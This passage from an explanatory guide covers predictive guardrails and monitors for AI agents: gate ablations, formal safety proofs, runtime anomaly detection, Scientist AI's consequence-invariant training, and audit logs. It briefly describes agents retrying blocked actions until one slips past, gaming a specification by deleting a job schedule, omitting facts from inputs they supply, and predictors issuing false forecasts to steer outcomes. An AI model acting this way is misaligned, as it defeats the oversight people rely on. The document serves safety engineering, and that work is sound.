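The gate also raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per workflow (6.3 times as many) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.2 times as many). *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes a lighter risk predictor to reduce this kind of overhead. Training a model specifically as a guardrail may also improve the results. *JANUS* (2026) trained one using simulated sequences of actions, and reports fewer successful attacks on four benchmarks with no loss of performance on harmless tasks.

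### Missed risks behind high accuracy

To check whether the predictions were right, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs, each with a proposed action, and asked whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. A horizon of one meant the proposed action, and a horizon of two meant the action after it. The longest horizon was six in the workflows and three in the household tasks.

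Several models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model warns about three of them and raises one false alarm. It is right about 92 actions, so its accuracy is 92%, while a model that never gave a warning would have an accuracy of 90%. But its *recall*, the share of risky actions it catches, is only 30%.

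The same problem hid the effect of a longer horizon. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Their warnings also became less likely to name a rule that the action broke. However, Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well, and some models recovered at later steps in the household tasks. Predicting every intermediate step didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B at a horizon of six, with the full workflow rules, it gave higher accuracy but lower recall than predicting the later risk directly.

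A wrong prediction at a long horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model misjudged the danger. To predict whether the sixth action will be risky, the model must also predict what the agent will do by then. The test measures these horizons only in the agent's actions, so it would leave out a packaging job that fails three weeks after the agent deletes a folder.

### Replacing the predictions with nonsense

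If a guardrail improves safety because the agent understands the predicted consequences, replacing the predictions with nonsense should remove the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the workflows with the gate switched on. In separate runs, they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, garbled its key words, or reversed the whole prediction. In another, they replaced the prediction with the result of running the proposed action in a sandbox. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

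| Feedback | What the agent read | Verdict at the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | Nothing | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | The prediction and advice | The model's own | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant | Unrelated text | The model's own | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | The opposite prediction | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox | What happened in the sandbox | Based on that result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

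Qwen, GLM and Gemini all got their highest safety scores from predictions that were deliberately reversed. With these predictions, GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, while Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion.

The safety score subtracts penalties for violations, so an agent that does almost nothing loses very few points. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed actions are risky and the predictions are perfect. A normal gate blocks those 10, while a reversed gate blocks the other 90 and lets the risky ones through. But an agent that can't take the ordinary steps of a task may never get far enough to propose the risky ones. Similarly, a guardrail that blocked every command would prevent an agent from deleting the wrong folder, but also from freeing any disk space.

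The run with irrelevant text is weaker evidence against foresight because the gate still used the consequence model's real verdict, even though the agent could no longer read why the guardrail had rejected an action. The same is true of the runs with missing, garbled or filler explanations. These runs show that Qwen and GLM didn't need a meaningful explanation to keep their safety scores up, but not that the verdicts were useless. The explanations did seem to help the agents find an acceptable way to finish their work, since Qwen's completion score fell by 10.5 points when it read irrelevant text. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when its explanations were missing, irrelevant or garbled, so it may have used them to avoid violations too.

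### Why a correct prediction may not be enough

The sandbox gave the agent information about the proposed action that was accurate within the limits of the available safety checks. Gemini's safety score rose to 82.4, from 72.2 with ordinary predictions. But Qwen's and GLM's scores fell slightly, and all three models still committed some violations.

One reason is that the sandbox tested each action separately, and steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose an agent deletes the only backup of the old build files, and the sandbox confirms its prediction that every program will still work. Later it deletes the files, and the same prediction is correct again. But when the packaging job needs the files next month, nobody can restore them. To catch this, the check on the second deletion would have to test whether a backup still exists.

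An agent may also try to follow good advice and fail. In one household task run with ordinary predictions, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch it off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The consequence model's second prediction mentioned that the strip was still live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour. The run failed its safety check.

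When a guardrail allows retries, a dangerous action gets several chances to pass. If the guardrail wrongly accepts the action 20% of the time and each verdict is independent, the chance that the action passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An engineer can reduce this risk by requiring a person's approval when an agent proposes a blocked action again without having removed the danger.

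### What to measure before relying on a guardrail

The most important figure is recall on risky actions, measured separately at each horizon. The test should use risky actions that this agent has proposed, run in a sandbox to establish what they do. Delayed harms also need a horizon in days, like the 35 days for the folder. With only 20 risky actions at some horizon, a guardrail that catches them all could still have a true recall as low as 86%, by the same calculation as for a run of harmless deletions. The engineer should also record how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks, since a guardrail that blocks everything has perfect recall.

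The engineer also needs to know whether the predictions are responsible for any improvement. That takes four runs of the same tasks, all in a sandbox because some will let dangerous actions through:

1. No guardrail.
2. The normal guardrail.
3. The normal verdicts with irrelevant explanations.
4. Random verdicts that block the same share of proposals as the normal guardrail.

The third run tests whether the explanations help. The fourth, with random verdicts, is a control that Zhao and colleagues didn't include. Their reversed predictions changed both how many actions the gate blocked and which ones, whereas random verdicts change only which ones. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 20 of 100 tasks without a guardrail and in 8 with the normal one. If it breaks a rule in 9 tasks when the gate blocks at random, nearly all the improvement came from blocking that many actions, regardless of which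 ones. If it breaks a rule in 18, the guardrail was identifying the dangerous actions. For each run, the engineer should also count the tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, because otherwise a gate that stops all work would look like the safest choice.

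## Predictors designed to be open to audit

An engineer can compare a guardrail with one that blocks at random to show that it picks out dangerous actions, but the comparison doesn't show why the guardrail predicts that one action will cause harm and another will be safe. If the guardrail is an ordinary language model, the engineer can read only the explanation it generates, which may have little to do with the verdict. Two research proposals would build the predictor so that an outsider can inspect its assumptions and follow the steps from them to a forecast. Nobody has built a general-purpose version of either, so the proposals are supported mostly by argument.

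### Proving an action safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that an action meets the specification according to the model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

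For the folder, the world model could be a list of every scheduled job and the files it reads. The specification could be that no job due in the next 35 days reads a deleted file. The verifier would have to show, for every job on the list, that the command deletes none of the files the job reads.

Such a proof is easy to check, even when it is hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. An outsider who trusts the checker can accept the proof without understanding it or knowing anything about the agent that proposed the action.

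The proof establishes that the deletion is safe if the list of jobs is right. If the list leaves out the monthly packaging job, the proof is still valid and the job still fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, an agent with a proof covering n steps will really meet the specification with a probability of at least

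(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.1%, that is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. The formula is also valid only if ε holds for the steps the agent chooses, but planning can favour steps where the model is wrong.

One remedy is to have the model include every possibility it can't rule out. It could assume that each job might read any file its account has permission to open, instead of listing the files each job reads. The verifier must then show that the deletion is safe in every such case. The engineer needs to know that some account can open the folder, but no longer needs to know what the packaging job does. But the proof will also fail for many harmless deletions.

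In the UK, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a "gatekeeper" that would combine a formal world model and safety specifications for one field, such as an energy network, with machine-learning components that propose actions. ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work, but has since redirected that part of the programme toward applications. In its revised thesis, ARIA cites the pace of frontier AI as one change since 2024. The programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. The programme's director, Dalrymple, has urged monitoring and restrictions in the meantime because guarantees may arrive too late, according to DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks*.

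### Comparing predictions with events

Because a valid proof can rest on a false assumption, Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs. In their example of a self-driving car, a failed check makes the car switch to a backup system that assumes less about its surroundings. The most direct check compares the model's predictions with events as they happen and stops the system when they conflict.

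Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tried this with DreamerV3, a system that trains a consequence model and a policy together. They kept the consequence model running after training:

1. At each time step t, the model predicts the next 16 observations, assuming that the policy keeps choosing the actions.
2. The robot acts, and the monitor records the real observations.
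3. After 16 steps, the monitor averages the absolute differences between the predicted observations x̂ and the real ones x: eₜ = (1/16) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, where i runs from 1 to 16.
4. If the error passes a threshold, the monitor can trigger a response such as an emergency stop.

They trained each system normally and then changed something without warning.

| System | Change | Error before | Error after |
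|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking figure | Gravity raised by 50% | 2 or less | Rose with each fall |
| Simulated robot arm | Gear ratio of the elbow tripled | About 0.4 | About 1.0 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Sudden push | Below 0.25 | Peak above 0.5 |
| Real 600-gram quadcopter | Blow from a broomstick | Noisier than in simulation | Clear peak |

The method detected all four changes, including one outside simulation, using no knowledge of the task. But the robot arm results show that choosing a threshold would be hard. Earlier in the same run, the prediction error had peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up a ball as usual. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would have stopped the arm during normal work. Domberg and Schildbach plotted the errors without setting a threshold, so they report no false alarm rate.

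In other experiments, some changes showed up in individual measurements but not in the average error, so the researchers suggest monitoring measurements separately or in groups. They also warn that a prediction error doesn't measure danger. A car that drifts sideways is usually in more danger than one slightly ahead of its predicted position, and someone has to build that knowledge into the monitor.

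For a software agent, comparison helps most when harm builds up in small steps. The agent that followed Windows junctions into live files deleted about 470 files a second. A monitor that compared each path with the predicted folder could have stopped it at the first wrong file, while one that checked once a minute could have let it delete about 28,000. Comparison doesn't help with the packaging job, because there is no conflict to detect until three weeks after the deletion.

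Probabilities also need a different test, since an event with a 1% chance sometimes happens. One option is to keep a running total of the evidence against the model. Suppose the model gives each action at most a 1% chance of causing an error, and the engineer worries that the true rate is 10%. The monitor starts with a total of 1. It multiplies the total by 0.10/0.01, or 10, after each error and by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, after each success, and stops the agent if the total reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of ever stopping the agent is at most 1 in 20, however long it runs. Two errors in the first 18 actions are enough to stop it. If the true rate is 10%, the monitor stops the agent after a little under 30 actions on average.

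### Separating facts from claims

A formal model of everything an agent might affect would be enormous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that keeps ordinary language but changes how the predictor learns from it. The design is called *Scientist AI* because developers would train it to explain data, without giving it goals to pursue in the world. One part generates theories, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. The system could also serve as a predictive guardrail.

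*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for its central component, the Predictor, which receives a question and returns a probability. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a fixed set of starting beliefs (the *prior*) and all the training data.

Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts every record into one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a *communication act*, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. Suppose a note in the folder describes the old builds as safe to delete. An ordinary language model learns that people write such notes about old builds, whereas the Predictor's data would contain the statement "a note from the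 build team, dated March 2024, describes these files as safe to delete". "Some job reads these files" is a separate statement with an unknown truth value, and the engineer can ask about it directly.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that could account for the data or affect the answer. Whenever someone has claimed something, one of these must be that the claim is true. The Predictor gives each statement a probability and can combine them into a forecast. For the folder, the result might look like this:

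- There is a 2% chance that an unlisted job reads the files. If one does, a job will certainly fail after the deletion.
- If none does, the chance that a job fails is the usual 6%.
- The forecast is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 6%, or about 8%.

An auditor can dispute the 2% by searching the server for unlisted jobs, which is much more useful than disputing a bare 8%.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

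An agent rewarded for accuracy may give a false forecast to steer people toward an outcome that is easier to predict, as with the two repairs. Bengio and colleagues try to remove that incentive through *consequence-invariant* training. Developers fix the dataset in advance, and training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for departing from the posterior, but not for bringing about a worse future.

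The formal definition uses a symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If Q is the predictor before a training update and Q′ is the predictor after it, the training process ν must satisfy

ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q)

The relabelled update must be exactly as likely as the original. Training that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would fail this test, because it would treat a predictor and its mirror image differently.

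The requirement limits how anyone can use a track record. A developer who measures how well several versions forecast after release and keeps the best one is selecting by consequences. The developer may use the observed outcomes only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. But no rule about training can stop customers from selecting predictors in the same way.

When a forecast could fulfil itself, several different answers might each prove correct if given. The surrounding software has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

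### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system acts with the chance if it abstains. It uses *log-odds*, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

Δ = logit P(harm if it acts) − logit P(harm if it abstains)

Δ is the log-odds of harm if the agent acts minus the log-odds if it abstains, with negative results counted as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer or blocks the action. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the agent acts and 0.1% if it abstains. The log-odds are −4.6 and −6.9, so Δ is about 2.3. A threshold of 2 would block the action, and a threshold of 3 would allow it. In the folder example, where the chances are 8% and 6%, Δ is only 0.3.

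Because the rule uses log-odds, it is much more sensitive to increases in small risks than in large ones. A rise from 0.001% to 0.01% also gives a Δ of 2.3, while a rise from 10% to 50% gives 2.2. With a threshold of 2.25, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second, which adds 40 percentage points of risk. An engineer would therefore want an absolute limit as well.

The rule also treats abstaining as the cautious choice, even when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when the disk will fill up overnight and stop the database. Bengio and colleagues leave the threshold for such cases to separate analysis.

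Small increases can also accumulate. If ten actions each add 0.5 to the log-odds of the same harm, and the increases add up, a risk of 0.1% becomes 13%, even though each action is well below a threshold of 2. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone deploying the system must work out how the increases combine. They suggest a total risk budget as one way to limit the increases.

### The safety bound

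Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor on the way. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit over the whole deployment. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

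Nobody can yet calculate either number, and the theorem follows from their definitions by simple arithmetic. The theorem's usefulness depends on the reasons for expecting both numbers to be small. For C, the reason is consequence-invariance, which means that training could favour the dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation.

For R, the reason is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 dangerous replies to each. If one predictor in 100 misjudged any given reply, and the errors were independent, the share that misjudged all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

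Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily be related. A predictor that can't recognise slowly growing dependence might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason, and the dangerous share might then be closer to one in 100. Bengio and colleagues also note that the expected rarity could disappear if dangerous errors hardly affect the loss.

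The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which could differ from the actual harm, so its bound, like the proof, is only as reliable as the information behind it. If the data contain no trace of the packaging job, even a perfect Predictor may rate the deletion as fairly safe.

Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Most of the accidents described so far are of this kind, since one wrong expectation about a folder or a variable was enough to cause them. They also exclude misuse, manipulated training data, hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of any agent built around a Predictor.

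Much of the design has yet to be turned into an algorithm. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but not how to do it. They sketch a training objective that keeps forecasts of the future from influencing beliefs about the past, but haven't shown that it satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance. They report no experiments. A full test would be expensive because the design rules out starting from an existing language model, although they suggest that adapting one could provide early evidence.

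### Can a model be both readable and accurate?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. They put simulators that a neural network has learned from data near the bottom. They rank causal models that human experts have fully audited higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics higher still. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but describes them as still hard to build.

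People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They would model people pessimistically, as they would other complex systems, by allowing for a range of possible behaviour. This keeps the model readable, but the wider the range, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That shows at most that an accurate model could exist inside such an AI, not that anyone could read it. Their better reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets critics find those assumptions.

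In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a model of physical objects isn't enough, because much of the harm an AI can do depends on people. For example, deleting the build files matters because a customer expects a package every month. Worden concludes that a world model must cover social and mental life, and that its builders must use symbolic AI or conventional software because nobody can form a workable theory of a large neural network. These two demands are hard to meet together because handwritten rules tend to be least accurate for human behaviour.

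To argue against neural networks, Worden describes a calculator that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Worden concludes that 120 correct answers show a tester only that those 120 entries are right, which is too pessimistic. If the 120 questions are a random sample of the ones people will ask, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 2.5%. But that bound doesn't cover questions chosen to cause a mistake, and an agent that keeps revising a plan until it passes the guardrail is choosing its questions in a similar way.

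One compromise is to learn an accurate model and derive a simpler one from it to use in proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents do this continually, and cites work that measures how much accuracy the simplification loses. An engineer could add that loss to the error allowance in any guarantee. Some safe actions would still be impossible to prove safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes this limit to individual cases that contain more information than a fixed formal system can capture, and more computing power doesn't remove it. A sound verifier would have to leave those cases uncertified, which reduces usefulness but not safety.

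Scientist AI is designed to be readable through the statements its Explainer suggests, but a neural network still assigns the probabilities. The list of statements might therefore look sensible while something else in the network determines the answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the forecast is calculated from the probabilities of the listed statements, and that training penalises inconsistent probabilities. They concede that the network could still encode beliefs it can't express in words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

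### Who checks the specification?

A proof can't show that its specification is wrong. If the specification for the folder is that no scheduled job ends with an error code, an agent could satisfy it by deleting the schedule. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this general problem, in which a measure that tracks safety in normal conditions stops doing so once a system optimises for it. They suggest starting with narrow properties that people can write down completely, such as a DNA synthesiser being unable to produce certain pathogens. For broader properties, AI systems could search for cases where two candidate specifications disagree, and people could decide which is right. They add that society should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

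Scientist AI lets its designers define harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor can take several readings of the definition into account. If one plausible reading of "damage to the build system" includes deleting the schedule, that reading raises the estimated risk. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how to choose the right definition. They argue that it needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the training. That argument is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but it is weaker when the guardrail supervises an agent, because an agent that revises its proposals until one passes is more likely to find any gap in the definition.

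### Can anyone test the assumptions?

Some of the assumptions are easy to test. An engineer can compare a list of jobs with the scheduler's log, or check whether a learned model gives enough weight to theories that scientists already trust. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Predictor the same question in different words or languages. They also suggest comparing its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether someone has made that claim. If these always match, the Predictor may have learned only what people tend to write.

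The safety bound is much harder to test. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because by the 3/n rule even 3,000 harmless predictors would only show that the dangerous share is below about 0.1%, a million times higher than one in a billion. A random sample is also hard to obtain, because R concerns untrained networks, which almost never have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling methods from statistical physics that might help, but accept that such tests can't certify the claim without a theoretical argument.

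In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that if predictions go unchecked, a confident but wrong forecast could make a dangerous action look certified. They call such a forecast a *predictive safety illusion*. A formal-looking proof or a neat list of probabilities could make it more persuasive.

### What an audit log must contain

The ability to inspect a predictor is of little use after an accident unless someone can reconstruct what information it had and how it produced its prediction. For the designs above, this requires a log with at least the following entries.

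| Entry | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| The exact action, and every earlier proposal that the guardrail rejected | Whether the agent kept trying until something passed |
| Everything the predictor received, with the source and time of each item | Whether a false or outdated record caused the mistake |
| The exact versions of the model, its training data, the specification and any proof checker | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
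| The model's assumptions and the conditions it covers | Whether the action fell outside them |
| The chance of harm with and without the action, and the proof or statements behind it | Which step of the reasoning failed |
| The threshold, the verdict, the risk used so far and any human override | Whether the decision followed the rules |
| Later observations with their sources, including alarms and missing readings | Whether the prediction was right |
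| Any use of those observations to train or choose a model | Whether training stayed consequence-invariant |

The sources in the second row are easy to neglect. Liu and colleagues' security requirements include keeping logs, stored memories and tool outputs attributable and trustworthy. If the agent supplied the list of scheduled jobs, it could have left one out, and the predictor's forecast would be no more independent than the agent's own.

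Besides keeping the log out of the agent's reach, the engineer can include in each entry a cryptographic hash of the previous one. If someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash, they can detect whether anyone has changed or removed an earlier entry.

Suppose the packaging job fails three weeks after the deletion. The auditor loads the stored version of the model, gives it the stored inputs and gets the same forecast of 8%, including the 2% chance of an unlisted job, so the log matches what the predictor calculated. The auditor then checks the source of the job list and finds that it covered only the build server's scheduler, while the packaging job runs from another machine.

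## Testing the assumptions behind a prediction

The prediction about the folder was wrong because the agent assumed that the build server's scheduler listed every job that read the files. Someone could have tested that assumption before the deletion. Checking assumptions is often the easiest way to find a wrong prediction in time to change the action.

### From assumptions to a forecast

1. List what must be true of the situation for the prediction to hold.
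2. Predict the result again with each assumption false, and keep the assumptions that change it.
3. Check those by observation, without altering anything.
4. If nobody can observe whether an assumption holds, vary it and see whether the forecast moves as it should.

Suppose the agent's clean-up command reads a folder's path from a variable and deletes everything in that folder. If the variable is empty, the command starts at the top of the file system and deletes whatever it has permission to delete. The agent forecast an 8% chance of a failed job by adding a 2% chance that an unlisted job reads the files to the usual 6% failure rate, but it didn't account for the possibility of an empty variable.

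Let a be the chance that an assumption is false, h₁ the chance of harm if it is false, and h₀ the chance of harm if it is true. The forecast should be

h₀ + a(h₁ − h₀)

An assumption therefore matters only if it could be false and its failure would change the result. The table uses an h₀ of 6%.

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Chance of a failed job if it is false | Added to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
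| The variable holds the folder's path | 5% | 100% | 4.7 points |
| No job on another machine reads the files | 2% | 100% | 1.9 points |
| The folder holds 212 GB | 10% | 6% | Nothing |

The folder's size doesn't affect whether a job fails, though it would matter for a prediction about free space. Accounting for the other two assumptions together gives a forecast of 12.5%.

The engineer can check the variable by printing it in the session that will run the command. The forecast falls to 7.9% if the variable holds the right path and rises to 100% if it is empty. The forecast before the check must equal the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.95 × 7.9% + 0.05 × 100% = 12.5%. An agent that forecasts 7.9% before the check, but would forecast 100% if it found the variable empty, is treating an empty variable as impossible without having checked.

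The check can also be wrong. If the agent prints the variable in its own session but the command runs in another, the values may differ. Suppose the check misses one empty variable in five. When it shows that the variable is set, there is still about a 1% chance that the variable is empty (0.01/0.96), and the forecast is 8.8%.

The engineer should compare the variable's value with the expected path, because a variable that isn't empty can still hold the wrong path. In the Guillemot incident, the variable held the path to the home directory, so checking only that it wasn't empty would have missed the error. It is safer still to write the path out in full, or to make the command stop unless the variable holds the expected path, because the prediction then no longer depends on the assumption that the variable is correct.

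### Which assumptions to check first

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, found that an agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to which of its beliefs to check first. Their agents worked in simulated environments that kept changing, and could use a step to check one belief. The method scored each belief on its importance to the task, whether the next action depended on it, the time since the last check, and the agent's own uncertainty.

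In an environment where tools depended on one another, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end of a run, compared with 31% when it checked at fixed intervals. Using only importance and dependence raised the share to 49%. Leaving out importance lowered it to 27%, and leaving out dependence lowered it to 31%.

An agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts will miss any false beliefs it is confident about. If it has ten false beliefs and is confident about seven, it will find at most three. The empty variable would probably be among the seven, since the agent didn't think to mention it. Song and Cai tested only GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer agents.

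### Varying what nobody can observe

The engineer may have no access to the other machines that could read the folder. In that case, the engineer can give separate copies of the agent the same situation with one fact changed:

- If no job outside the build server reads the files, the forecast should be about 6%.
- If a job on another machine reads them every month, it should be close to 100%.
- If the disk comes from a different manufacturer, it shouldn't move.

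As with coherence checks, using separate copies keeps the agent from adjusting its answers to fit one another. If the copy that knows about the outside job still answers 9%, the agent hasn't connected the job with the deletion, and its original forecast is of very little use. If all three answers are right, the agent understands the connection, but the engineer still doesn't know whether such a job exists.

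The answers do show how much that uncertainty matters. If the engineer will accept a risk of up to 10%, the deletion is acceptable only if the chance of an outside job, a, is below about 4% (solving 6% + 94% × a = 10% gives a = 4.3%). The agent estimated 2%, but an engineer who knows that other teams often read from this server might estimate 20%, which makes the risk about 25%.

Consequence models for robots do badly on tests like this. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving, turning or resizing an object, that greatly affected how often a robot's policy succeeded. They then ran the same policy inside seven consequence models to see whether its success rate changed in the same way. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the model underestimated the change in success rate. Even the best model for each type of scene change got the direction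 of that change right only 59% to 76% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when the runs were repeated in the original simulator.

In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Zhang and colleagues chose changes with large effects, which are easier to understate than to overstate, but that doesn't explain why some predictions were in the wrong direction.

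Varying the action instead of the scene exposes a similar weakness. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements and ran them to find out which failed. On one set of tasks, a released model rated 79% of the failing movements as likely successes. Its average AUROC over four sets was 0.49, no better than chance. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was given an instruction in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of the robot lifting it. The paper's explanation is that models train mostly on successful attempts and so generate the usual outcome.

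Training on the altered movements and their real results lowered the share of failures rated as successes to 30% on the first set of tasks and raised AUROC to 0.74. But a model can also make few of these errors by predicting failure too often. On another set, the model rated only 2.5% of failing movements as successes, but it also rated 99% of successful movements as failures. A checker should therefore vary assumptions to make some situations safer and others more dangerous.

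### Looking for reasons an action is wrong

An agent can follow most of this procedure itself. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, present a method called BlackSwan, which withholds any action that would change the environment until the agent has tried to prove it wrong:

1. **Expect.** The agent predicts what this one action will accomplish, before gathering any new evidence.
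2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the code or the task. The prompt suggests looking for the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, a hidden fact about the environment, and a mismatch with the words of the task.
3. **Test.** It looks for evidence using actions that only read, then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

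If the agent confirms even one suspicion, it doesn't take the action and instead writes a new version using what it found. Telling a reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT's forecasts for good and bad patches about equally. That kind of general pessimism can't block an action here, because the agent needs an observation that confirms a particular suspicion.

In one task, a user wanted to disable the phone alarms for work meetings that coworkers had canceled by email. The agent had searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails, and proposed disabling two alarms. It suspected, among other things, that someone might have canceled in other words, so it searched again using other phrases. It found an email titled "Skip this time?" and disabled a third alarm. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence that an action is right, searched for "cancel", found the same two emails, and approved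 the unfinished work.

The agent has to finalize its list of suspicions before it gathers evidence. Oh and colleagues argue that otherwise it tends to raise only the suspicions it expects to settle easily, and the evidence shapes the suspicions it is supposed to test. The agent also has to give a verdict on every suspicion on the list, so it can't quietly drop an inconvenient one.

### How well BlackSwan works

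In the main test, the model Qwen3.5-27B attempted the 417 harder tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps. The table shows the share of tasks completed with extended reasoning ("thinking") on and off.

| Method | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE (advice learned from training tasks) | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, as rerun by Oh and colleagues | 63.5% | 55.0% |
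| ACCORD, as originally published | 69.8% | Not reported |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BlackSwan led the strongest alternative by 14.9 points with thinking on and 25.2 with it off. The lead with thinking off depends partly on how many worked examples the prompts include. Each method in the reruns received one, but ACCORD, given three, reached 71.9% with thinking on and 69.3% with it off. That roughly halves BlackSwan's lead with thinking off, to about 12 points.

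BlackSwan also improved results with three other models. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, it raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. The WebShop prompts for suspecting and testing also explained how the shop works, which may account for some of the gain.

Oh and colleagues then varied two parts of the method separately, with thinking off:

| Question the agent asks | Suspicions or requirements written down first | Formed during testing |
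|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the agent wrote down its suspicions first. But all four versions did far better than an agent with no checking, which scored 48%, so much of the improvement probably comes from making the agent look again before it acts.

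With thinking on, the method cost about $0.45 per task, 9.4 times as much as the roughly $0.05 per task without checking. That is roughly $1.50 for each additional task completed. GLM-5.3-Flash already completed 77.5% of the tasks, and BlackSwan raised that to 83.5%, at more than $5 per additional task at the same token prices. *From Word to World* (2025) found that checking WebShop actions against a consequence model's predictions raised success, but allowing more checks didn't steadily increase the gains.

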